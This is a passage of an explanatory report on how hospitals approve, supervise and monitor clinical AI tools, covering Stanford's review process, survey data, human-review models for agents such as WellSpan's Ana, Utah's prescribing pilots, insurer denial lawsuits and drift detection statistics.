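Reviewers can approve a tool for one purpose, at one threshold or for a limited time. UC Davis Health in California had evaluated 20 models and approved 14, some on condition of a successful pilot, according to *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)*, its undated report on the committee's work since March 2021. Duke University's default is to stop when the evidence is unclear. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs its programme, says in *Duke’s Human Approach to AI in Health Care* that if it isn't clear whether a tool saves work without introducing errors, "we do not move forward".

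A committee of hospital and medical school leaders at Stanford meets monthly to read the first-stage reports and recommend which projects should continue. Callahan and colleagues describe the first six.

| Proposed use | Patients affected per year | Could it pay for itself? | Moved to implementation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | about 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | about 5,800 | Yes | No |
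| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | No | No |
| Finding severe heart attacks in the emergency department | about 150 | No | No |
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | about 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | about 2,700 | No | No |

Stanford did not recommend the heart attack tool because it would help too few patients for its cost. The cancer project required full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group of patients, but the reviewers noted that including more types of cancer could change the result. When Stanford does not recommend a project, its team explains what changes might lead to a different answer, so applicants know whether to revise or drop the proposal.

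Callahan and colleagues say that a tool does not have to pay for itself to be approved, but neither of the two tools that advanced needed outside money. One was the billing tool, even though reviewers had warned that it could increase what patients pay. Six cases are too few to show that money decided the outcome, but a board whose hospital uses a similar process could still ask how often reviewers approve tools that benefit patients and lose money.

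Stanford still uses FURM. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, said in January 2026 that the hospital now distinguishes "hard" value, such as savings or shorter hospital stays, from "soft" value (Healthcare Innovation, *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models*, 2026). The hospital uses AI scribes for their soft value. They do not lead doctors to see more patients, but Sharp believes they improve the visits.

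### How many hospitals test their tools

The best national figures cover predictive AI and come from the AHA's 2024 survey of hospital IT, which the federal health technology office, ASTP/ONC, analysed. Most hospitals that used predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models, but fewer said they had evaluated all or most of them.

| What hospitals evaluated | At least some models | All or most models |
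|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023, and the share that tested them for bias rose from 44%. In total, 66% of hospitals said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and 60% named department heads. Respondents could choose several answers, and 74% did. This may mean that several people check each model, or that each expects someone else to do it.

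Everson and colleagues used the same survey and found that about 47% of hospitals did all three kinds of evaluation for most or all of their models, while 33% did none of the three for that many models. Their sample was slightly larger because it included hospitals whose models were not built into the EHR.

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test AI. The hospitals reported on themselves, and nobody checked their answers. A hospital could say it had evaluated a model for accuracy whether it ran one query on last year's records or a six-month silent test. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and those with something to report may have been more willing to respond. Of the respondents, 15% did not know whether their hospital evaluated models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it evaluated them for bias. If the person who knows the hospital's IT best can't say whether anyone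 has checked for bias, the board is unlikely to know either.

In a more recent survey, the Pittsburgh health system UPMC and KLAS Research, a firm that rates health software, asked just over two dozen leaders about tools from outside vendors, including generative AI. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that 92% of health systems test such tools before using them, but only 44% have a dedicated data platform or environment for this. Some of the testing was informal, such as limited pilots. Because the sample was so small, a single answer could move a result by about four percentage points. UPMC also promotes its own platform for testing AI, which gives it a reason to emphasise the shortage.

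### Tools that avoid the review

A review that begins only when someone requests a tool will miss tools that arrive without a request, probably most often as features in EHR updates. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with predictive AI from their EHR developer were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be already using generative AI, rather than planning to use it within a year, than hospitals that got their predictive models only from other sources. They suggest that adoption depends more on the EHR supplier and on money than on a hospital's ability to test the tools.

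Hospitals can keep each new feature in a vendor's release turned off until someone has given it a risk tier, much as Memorial Health did when it held back 50 of Epic's AI features. They have to sort features by risk first because fully reviewing all of them would take too long. In 2024, Stanford had enough staff to complete one stage of one assessment a month. At that rate, the first stage alone would take more than four years for 50 features.

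Tools that staff build themselves are easier to miss. Duke's oversight covers algorithms from the start of development, so its own staff must register theirs too. That rule works if the person building the tool knows about it and thinks of the tool as an algorithm. A nurse manager who uses AI to build a small scheduling application in an afternoon may not. Controlling access to patient data is a more dependable check. Most useful clinical applications need access to the EHR, and the IT department can refuse it until the tool is in the registry. This would not stop someone from copying patient data into the application by hand.

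Staff also use public chatbots and transcription apps without asking anyone, and most officials in the Imprivata survey said AI was going into use without IT's approval. A ban is hard to enforce on people's own phones. After ChatGPT appeared, Stanford built a secure alternative called Secure GPT, opened it to the whole organisation and watched how people used it. Stanford used what it learned to build ChatEHR, which lets staff ask questions about a patient's record.

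Stanford then turned some of the most frequent requests into automations that run on a schedule or after a certain event. This is a sensible way to find out what staff need, but it gradually changes the risk. A doctor who asks a chatbot to summarise a chart will probably read the answer, but an automation can summarise the chart of every patient on a ward whether or not anybody reads the results. The automation therefore needs its own review, even though the hospital has already approved the underlying model.

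### The cost of delay

Patients and staff go without a useful tool while their hospital reviews it. CommonSpirit argues that hospitals should not treat AI as uniquely dangerous, because they already use drugs, infusion pumps and ordinary software, all of which can seriously harm patients, and have established ways of introducing them. On this view, a low-risk tool should not have to wait for a special review just because it contains AI.

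This is a good argument against special queues, but not for less testing. American laboratories must confirm in-house that a new FDA-cleared test performs as the manufacturer claims before they report patients' results from it. A hospital that treated a sepsis model like a laboratory test would routinely validate it locally.

Health systems seldom publish how long their reviews take. Intermountain's 30 days is a target, and Stanford's figures are planning estimates. They do allow a rough calculation, using a standard result about queues called Little's law:

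**assessments in progress = assessments completed per month × months each one takes**

Callahan and colleagues calculated that completing one assessment a month would mean working on two at a time, so each should take about two months. A tool has to pass three stages, and each counts as a separate assessment. If the later stages take as long as the first and follow one after another, a tool would need about six months, plus any wait for the monthly committee. Twelve assessments a year would cover all three stages for four tools, which fits Stanford's goal of deploying three to five. By comparison, Inova adds at least 12 AI features every month.

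Stanford justifies this effort mainly by the cost of a mistake. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating one model into a hospital's workflow costs more than $200,000, not including the review, so rejecting one poor model early could pay for a lot of reviewing.

The Michigan results give some idea of how a delay would have affected patients. Over ten and a half months, Epic's model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received prompt antibiotics, or about 17 a month. A two-month review would therefore have meant losing at most about 35 useful warnings, while sparing staff nearly 1,200 false alarms. Waiting would probably have been worthwhile, especially if the review led the hospital to tune the model or choose a better one. But a two-month delay could lead to avoidable deaths if a model caught most of the cases clinicians were missing.

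Hospitals that test AI thoroughly seem to adopt generative AI somewhat later but no less often. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with all three evaluation practices were 12.1 percentage points less likely than those with just one to be using generative AI already, as opposed to planning to within a year. But before adjustment for other differences, about 80% of hospitals with all three practices were either using it or planning to, compared with 79% of those with one and 48% of those with none. The survey cannot show that testing caused the delay, and some hospitals may not have carried out their plans.

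Much of the remaining delay is avoidable. A hospital can run a silent test while its lawyers negotiate the contract, or accept another hospital's results for a low-risk scheduling tool. It can also set a deadline for reviewers to answer. If they miss it, the proposal should go to a senior executive rather than be approved automatically, because automatic approval would reward a department for submitting its riskiest tools when the reviewers are busiest.

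## Human review and limits on autonomy

Once a hospital approves an AI tool, it still has to decide how much the tool may do before a person checks its work. Hospitals often promise to keep a human "in the loop", but that phrase could describe a doctor who reads every prescription or a manager who looks at complaints once a month. How many errors people catch depends on when they see the tool's output, what they can compare it with and whether they can overrule it.

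### Four forms of review

The strictest form of human review is approval before each action, as when a doctor signs a draft note. Nothing takes effect until a person accepts it. Under a looser form, the tool acts while someone watches and can take over. WellSpan Health started this way in 2024 with Ana, its telephone agent, keeping a nurse on the line for the first 100 calls, according to Wicklund's *Why Your AI Should Be Talking to Patients You Don’t See*. WellSpan then switched to reviewing calls afterwards, and planned for a nurse to check each of the next thousand within a few hours. As volume grows, a hospital can review only a sample of calls. Without routine review, people look at the tool's work only after a complaint or an alarm.

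| Form of review | Time | Information | Skill | Freedom to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Enough to check every output before the patient needs it | The original record as well as the AI's output | Able to make the decision unaided | Can reject an output without a penalty for slow work |
| Power to intervene | Full attention while the tool runs | A live view of what the tool is doing | Able to recognise trouble within seconds | Can take over without asking anyone |
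| Review afterwards by sample | Protected hours, soon enough to undo any harm | The full record and what happened to the patient | Able to judge a case and notice patterns | Can report faults to someone other than the tool's sponsor |
| No routine review | None until something goes wrong | Logs that let an investigator reconstruct events | Able to investigate | Can get the tool suspended |

Of the conditions for effective human review, time is probably the easiest to lose. An employee who approves 300 of an agent's steps in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, even with no breaks. Monitoring calls live is also difficult, because someone who has heard hundreds of normal calls in a row stops expecting a bad one.

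One tool can have several forms of review at once. Nurses assess the patients whom Epic's sepsis model flags, but nobody routinely checks the low scores it gives to most other patients, including every patient whose sepsis it misses. A hospital could truthfully say that a nurse reviews every alert even though most of the model's output gets no routine review.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

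Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for a society of surgeons, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) consider it especially dangerous when the output is plausible but wrong. They add that language models can make mistakes with great confidence, and less predictably than people do.

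Rob Allen, chief executive of Intermountain Health, told a panel covered by the AHA about a harmless error his organisation had found in an AI chart summary. A nurse had written a note about housekeeping staff preparing a room for the next patient, and the AI tool reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". Because nurses do wash patients, a reviewer who read only the summary would almost certainly have missed the error. Checking the nurse's note would have taken the time that the summary was meant to save.

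*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how errors in AI suggestions affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning, conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and each worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received correct suggestions, while the other received some suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. Those exposed to the errors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment.

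Both groups had AI, so that large gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. It does not establish that the misled doctors did worse than they would have done without AI. The planted errors were also more frequent than a hospital would tolerate in a working tool. In practice, doctors would have fewer chances to be misled but also less reason to stay alert. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, lists long shifts, falling vigilance and overconfidence in technology among the likely causes of uncritical acceptance. The trial's six written cases cannot reproduce conditions at the end of a night shift, so the effect on a ward could be larger.

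The trial shows that a 20-hour course is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice. Showing them how reliable the advice is likely to be may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained doctors. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. Some doctors, chosen at random, also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone.

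A hospital could copy this by marking doubtful summaries or drafts for closer reading. But models from different companies can make the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer may leave the reviewer less careful than no light at all. Hospitals can also test their own reviewers as the trials did, by planting known errors in practice cases and counting how many people catch them.

### WellSpan's telephone agent

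Ana, a generative AI agent, began by calling patients who were due for colorectal cancer screening. Only two of the first hundred or so had to be transferred to a person, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why a health system is launching a generative AI 'agent'*. A low transfer rate is hard to interpret on its own, because the software helps decide when to transfer a call, and a call it wrongly kept would look like a success. A nurse was also on the line for the first 100 calls, which was a much better check.

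By November 2025 the agent, Ana, was also answering calls from patients making appointments and handling other requests, as Southwick (2025) reports in *How WellSpan Health is using AI*. In July 2026 WellSpan Health announced plans for Ana to follow up with patients after discharge and check on those with chronic diseases, starting with calls to people who had missed imaging appointments. WellSpan will also try out voice tools that help clinicians with triage.

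It is unclear how many of Ana's more than 140,000 monthly calls a person checks. The AHA reports that a human reviews every interaction "before the system advances toward greater autonomy", and quotes the chief operating officer, Kasey Paulus, as saying that people review "all of these cases upfront". This could mean that staff check every call every month, or that they check every call only while a new task is on trial, as WellSpan did in 2024. The AHA also describes Ana's scope as outreach and safety monitoring only, but the agent answers incoming calls and books appointments too, so the AHA's account of review may not cover those calls. Neither the AHA nor WellSpan gives the number of reviewers.

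Simple arithmetic makes the first reading unlikely:

**hours of review = calls × share checked × minutes per call ÷ 60**

Checking all 140,000 calls at three minutes each would take 7,000 hours a month, or about 44 full-time staff working 160 hours each. Three minutes is a fair assumption because calls averaged 2.6 minutes in WellSpan's July figures (7,000 hours of conversation across 160,000 calls). The last column below uses the same illustrative 0.5% error rate as before and assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they hear.

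| Share of calls checked | Hours a month | Full-time staff | Faulty calls heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,000 | 44 | 700 |
| 10% | 700 | 4 or 5 | 70 |
| 1% | 70 | about half a post | 7 |

Listening to every call would take roughly as many hours as having people answer the phones. Reading transcripts would be quicker, and HIT Consultant (2024) reported around the launch that Ana provided detailed transcripts for clinicians to review. But if the software mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", its transcript may well say "fifty" too. Reviewers who rely on transcripts should also listen to some of the recordings.

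Full review during a trial is much cheaper. WellSpan's first 1,100 calls would have taken about 55 hours to check. How much reassurance that buys depends on the number of calls, and statisticians have a quick approximation for cases where reviewers find no serious errors at all:

**highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases checked**

For 1,100 flawless calls, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors is about 0.27% at 95% confidence. At Ana's current volume, that would still allow about 380 serious errors a month. This estimate assumes that later calls resemble those in the trial. A clean record in offering screening kits is weak evidence of how Ana would respond to a patient who is short of breath two days after surgery, so each new task needs its own period of full review.

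### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering Utah patients acne prescriptions written by software instead of a doctor. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses among eight topical medicines and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Nolla does not run hospitals, but its agreement with the state shows how an organisation can reduce human review in stages, on a schedule described in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

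| Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Prescriptions already issued, every week |
| All later patients | A sample of at least 10%, every month |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Under the pilot's terms, regardless of patient count, the company can apply to move on only if physicians agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI missed no "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full physician review.

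These rules are stronger than a general promise of oversight, but they rely on small samples. If the AI misses no hard stops among 100 patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, and among 500 patients it could be as high as 0.6%. The state's general description asks for a clean record over "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. The 95% agreement figure may also overstate how well the software performs, because automation bias will raise agreement unless the physicians decide on a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

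The monthly sample will miss many isolated errors. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 59% chance of missing all five. That risk is probably acceptable for a cream whose most likely side effect is dry skin, especially since patients check in weekly and can ask for a doctor at any hour. The same sample would be far too small for blood thinners.

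Utah has already tightened the rules for a separate pilot in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines before that group can advance, so a good record with one kind of drug no longer counts towards another. Hospitals could apply the same rule to an agent that handles several kinds of call.

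The advocacy group Public Citizen objects to the whole approach, warning in *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That accurately describes sampling, though hospitals already accept episodic review of much of their staff's work. Utah's medical licensing board protested that the state had not consulted it about Doctronic. Nolla, however, met the board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. This gives the reviewer some independence from the company. A hospital could do something similar by having someone outside the sponsoring department carry out the reviews.

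### Insurers and review in name only

The best-known allegations of empty human review concern health insurers, not hospitals. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleges that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off coverage. According to internal documents described by the news site STAT and summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If this is right, the reviewers were not free to disagree with the tool,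 even if they had the time and skill to do so.

UnitedHealth denies it. A spokesperson said that the tool helps inform families and providers about the care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

The complaint also alleges that only 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% isn't the algorithm's error rate, though people often quote it that way. The low rate of appeals is at least as troubling. Out of 10,000 denials, these figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nobody rechecking the other 9,980. A hospital that relies on complaints to find an AI tool's mistakes likewise leaves decisions unchecked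 when nobody complains.

Cigna's PxDx software compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. Plaintiffs suing Cigna say in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its physicians used the software to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". HEALTH CARE un-covered puts the alleged pace at about one denial a second, which is too fast for a doctor even to open a patient's file.

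Neither court has ruled on whether the central allegations are true. In the UnitedHealth case, the surviving claims rest on the company's statement to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over its internal AI Review Board's records about nH Predict. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026).

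The judge dismissed some claims against Cigna as late and found that three plaintiffs lacked standing, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the timetable both sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they would file arguments on that request until March 2027.

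Health systems that own an insurance plan could face similar claims. For other hospitals, the nearest equivalent is probably billing, where coders are not really reviewing the AI's suggestions if their productivity targets allow only a few seconds per chart or their managers question every departure from those suggestions. The UnitedHealth case also gives hospitals a reason to be accurate when they tell patients that a clinician checks an AI tool's work. A court may treat that statement as a promise, and an AI governance committee's records may become evidence of whether the hospital kept it.

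### A clinician in between, or autonomy on evidence

CommonSpirit prohibits AI from diagnosing or acting without a clinician in between. The rule is easy to explain, hard to evade, and ensures that a patient always has an identifiable person to hold responsible. Barchi, CommonSpirit's chief information officer, defends it by saying there is "no special rule that AI gets to play by". Read literally, CommonSpirit's rule would prohibit much of what the agent Ana does, since Ana books appointments without a clinician on the call.

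The case for granting AI systems autonomy based on evidence starts with the limits of human review. A tired doctor who approves nearly everything adds delay and cost but not much safety. Requiring approval in every case also takes up attention that reviewers could give to the riskiest ones. If a clinician had to be involved, some patients would pay far more for the service or go without it. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

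Good evidence on medical AI agents is scarce. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert evaluations. Researchers had measured safety and effects on clinical work less consistently. A high benchmark score may justify starting a supervised trial but not withdrawing the supervision.

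Saad Bashir of Amigo AI, which helps health systems build agents, suggests questions to ask before giving a tool more autonomy, including whether the vendor validated it on the hospital's own patients and whether staff can see the reasoning behind its outputs. The validation question is more useful, because a language model's written reasoning can be persuasive without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Seeing that reasoning may even strengthen automation bias.

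The amount of evidence required should depend on the potential harm. Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more damage or be harder to undo. By that standard, CommonSpirit's rule is a sensible default for diagnosis and treatment, where mistakes can be irreversible and the evidence is limited. It is too strict for confirming appointments if patients can easily reach a person and staff can reverse a mistake. A hospital could keep the rule and let its AI governance committee grant exceptions, one task at a time, after a period of full review.

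### What the board should decide

The board should decide which kinds of action AI may never take without a clinician's approval, because that is a judgement about how much risk to impose on patients. It should also say who can relax human review for other uses and what evidence they need. Ontario's sample policy goes further and requires a board resolution for the riskiest agents. Most boards don't need to vote each time an agent moves from having every action reviewed to having only a sample reviewed, as long as managers must meet benchmarks set before they see the results.

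Managers and clinicians are better placed than the board to choose the reviewers, the sample size and what appears on the reviewer's screen. But the board controls the budget, which limits how many calls reviewers can check. Two full-time reviewers can check about 6,400 three-minute calls a month, less than 5% of Ana's calls. If the hospital's policy promises that a person checks every call, a board that funds only two reviewers has in effect changed that policy.

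Before the tool goes into use, directors should also require a return to full review after a serious event, as Utah does. By the time one happens, the hospital may have reassigned the staff who used to do the work, and managers will have a strong reason to argue that the event was a one-off. The plan therefore has to specify who will do the extra reviewing, or whether the hospital will switch the tool off if nobody can.

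## Monitoring, stopping a tool and reporting to the board

A hospital can restore full human review or switch off an AI tool only if it notices that the tool has got worse. The 79% of hospitals that reported evaluating at least some predictive models after launch did not say how often. Patients' protection depends on how quickly the checks find a fault and whether anyone is required to act on it.

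### What hospitals measure

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care monitors its tools for system integrity (whether the tool is running properly and whether changes to other software have disrupted it), performance (whether it is still accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients). Each tool's monitoring plan lists the metrics, the review dates, who must act if a metric changes, and what that person should do. Hospitals probably find it easiest to leave out the responsible person and the required action, but without them a dashboard can show a problem for months before anyone acts.

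Ontario's sample policy requires continuous monitoring of clinical tools and covers most of the measures below. Each measure can mislead a hospital that relies on it alone.

| Measure | What a change may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are correct | The model has become less accurate | It also falls when the condition becomes rarer |
| Share of cases missed | More patients are going without a warning | Staff can measure it only by checking patients the tool did not flag |
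| Alert volume | The patients have changed, or the data feed is faulty | A real outbreak also raises it |
| Overrides by clinicians | Staff have stopped trusting the output | A very low rate may reflect automation bias |
| Results by patient group | The tool is failing some patients | Small groups give unreliable figures |
| Harm and near misses | Errors are reaching patients | Staff may not realise that the tool played a part |
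| Software changes | An update may explain a change in results | Vendors do not disclose every update |

The Ontario policy also tracks how many staff use each approved administrative tool. If hardly anyone uses the approved transcription tool, staff may well be using an unapproved one.

Five radiology societies recommend in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that hospitals re-evaluate their AI tools at least once a year, and more often if a failure could harm patients. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews because they cannot yet buy ready-made software that tracks performance continuously. Hospitals cannot count on vendors to monitor the tools either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues,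 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

### How long it takes to detect drift

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time as patients, data or software change. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research that found performance had declined in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. Those combinations came from many fields, so the figure does not estimate how many hospital tools will get worse.

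Dolin and colleagues recommend separate statistical tests for changes in the data and changes in performance. Testing for changes in the data is quick, since a computer can compare this month's patients with last year's without knowing who turned out to be ill. But a model may work just as well on a somewhat different mix of patients. To test performance, someone has to establish whether each alert was right, which may take days or weeks. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists this delay among the main obstacles to monitoring.

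Suppose that 20% of a sepsis model's alerts were correct when the hospital approved it, and the hospital wants to know if the share drops to 15%. (At Michigan, the first version of Epic's model managed 12%.) Clinicians review a random sample of alerts. Because any sample varies by chance, the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The standard formula is:

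**alerts to review = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²**

Here p₀ is the original share, 0.20, and p₁ is the lower share, 0.15. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and 80% the hospital chose. The hospital would need to review 368 alerts. Reviewers would expect about 74 of these to be correct if the share had not changed, and about 55 if it had dropped to 0.15. The hospital would investigate if reviewers found 60 or fewer correct alerts.

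| Correct alerts fall from 20% to | Alerts to review | At 20 reviews a week | At 100 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | about 2,400 | over two years | about 24 weeks |
| 15% | 368 | over four months | under four weeks |
| 10% | 83 | about a month | under a week |

If a review takes ten minutes, increasing the number of reviews from 20 to 100 a week would take about 13 more hours of clinicians' time each week. The hospital would then learn of the drop to 15% more than three months sooner. Small declines are impractical to detect this way at either rate.

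The calculation optimistically assumes that the hospital knows the original 20% precisely and that the whole sample comes from after the drop. It also pools all patients. A group that receives a tenth of the alerts would supply about two of every 20 reviews, so testing that group alone would take about three and a half years unless the hospital reviewed more of that group's alerts.

Checking more often also creates false alarms. A hospital that tested each week's alerts separately at the 5% significance level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changed. CUSUM (cumulative sum) handles this better by keeping a running total of how far results fall short of what the hospital expects, and signaling a problem only when the total passes a limit. A single bad week therefore has little effect, but a small shortfall that persists will eventually trigger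 the signal.

A monitoring signal can appear when the model has not become worse. If sepsis becomes less common in summer, for example, the share of correct alerts will fall even though the model assesses each patient as before. A model may also miss more patients while keeping a high share of correct alerts, if it flags only the most obvious cases. Reviewers therefore need a sample of patients whom the model did not flag.

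Some methods work without waiting for a confirmed diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that estimates how uncertain a radiology model is about each scan it checks for bleeding in the brain. The system warns the radiologist about a doubtful result straight away, and a rise in doubtful results could alert the hospital to drift. The system could miss errors when the model's estimated uncertainty is low, so the hospital would still need to compare some results with confirmed diagnoses.

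### When a tool changes the outcome

A useful tool changes the outcomes that the hospital would use to judge it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines this problem. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Nurses respond quickly, and early antibiotics prevent sepsis in 20 of them. The records will then show 20 cases of sepsis among 100 alerts, so the model will appear to have been right about 20 patients when it was right about 40. Its apparent accuracy will fall further if the nurses' response improves.

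The bias can also make the model look more accurate than it is. If clinicians order more tests for flagged patients, they will diagnose more sepsis in that group, including mild cases they would have missed in unflagged patients.

Retraining the model on the records in the example could make matters worse, because it would teach the model that the 20 patients who benefited most from an alert had been at low risk.

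The cleanest solution is to withhold alerts from some patients at random and compare the groups. Stanford sometimes does this in pilots, but it is hard to justify once clinicians believe the alerts save lives. Looking only at untreated patients is easier, but they usually went untreated because clinicians thought they were less ill, so the results are biased. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers the same problem in a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, and concludes that average performance is not necessarily the best thing to monitor.

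Chart review is the practical option for most hospitals. A clinician looks at what staff knew when the alert appeared and judges whether the alert was reasonable, ideally without knowing what happened to the patient afterwards. Reviewers will sometimes disagree, but a treated infection will no longer count automatically as a false alarm.

### An AI agent monitored in use

Evidence that monitoring improves a tool is scarce. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) provides some from Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to a visit and turns the conversation into chart entries such as diagnoses or medication orders. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and the EHR it runs in, funded the work and employs or contracts several of the authors.

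The company monitored Hyperscribe in four ways:

- **Scoring against rubrics.** Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 marking schemes for 823 cases, most of them from real visits. Before releasing a new version, the company had it write ten notes per case, and a language model scored them.
- **Clinicians' feedback.** Users could comment during or after a visit, and staff investigated the comments.
- **Technical performance.** Logs recorded delays, errors and each intermediate step.
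- **Cost.** The company tracked spending on computing and clinicians' time.

The feedback led to specific repairs. One clinician complained that the agent had recorded psychiatric problems as a patient's own when she was describing her father's. Engineers traced the error to vague instructions for recognising speakers. They rewrote the instructions to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to speech recognition software that was better at telling voices apart. Only two comments about this kind of mistake came in afterwards. Because the agent works in separate logged steps, the engineers could change one step without rebuilding the rest.

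The median rubric score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions. Most of the improvement probably came from the companies that supply the underlying language models. The first four versions, which included changes to instructions and structure, all scored between 83% and 84%. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the jump came with the fifth, when Canvas moved to newer models. Monitoring helped by showing that the new models were better before patients' charts depended on them.

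Error reports fell from 79% of feedback in September 2025 to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These are percentages of comments, not of notes, so they do not measure how often notes contained errors. There were only 107 comments, and the percentages could have come from as few as 14 in September and 20 in December. Early adopters who comment may also differ from other users.

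The agent also had a problem that would not show up in its median score. Shah and colleagues, describing how they classified investigations, give the example of one patient's data contaminating another's record, with the cause still unclear. A single case could put a wrong diagnosis or drug in someone's chart, so a hospital should consider suspending the agent if this happens, whatever its median score.

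This kind of monitoring takes a lot of clinicians' time. The rubrics took 919 hours to produce, and testing each version cost about $3,600 in computing. A vendor can spread the cost across its customers, but few hospitals could afford it for each tool. Hospitals can instead ask the vendor for such results and have their own staff check a sample of local notes.

### Who can stop a tool

Someone on duty must be able to suspend a tool without calling a meeting. Under the Ontario policy, the chief executive manages an AI incident and the board oversees the response, but the form for notifying directors lists suspending or continuing the tool among the decisions that management may ask the board to make. Managers should not wait for the board's answer, because the policy allows 48 hours for notice and WellSpan's telephone agent would handle more than 9,000 calls in that time.

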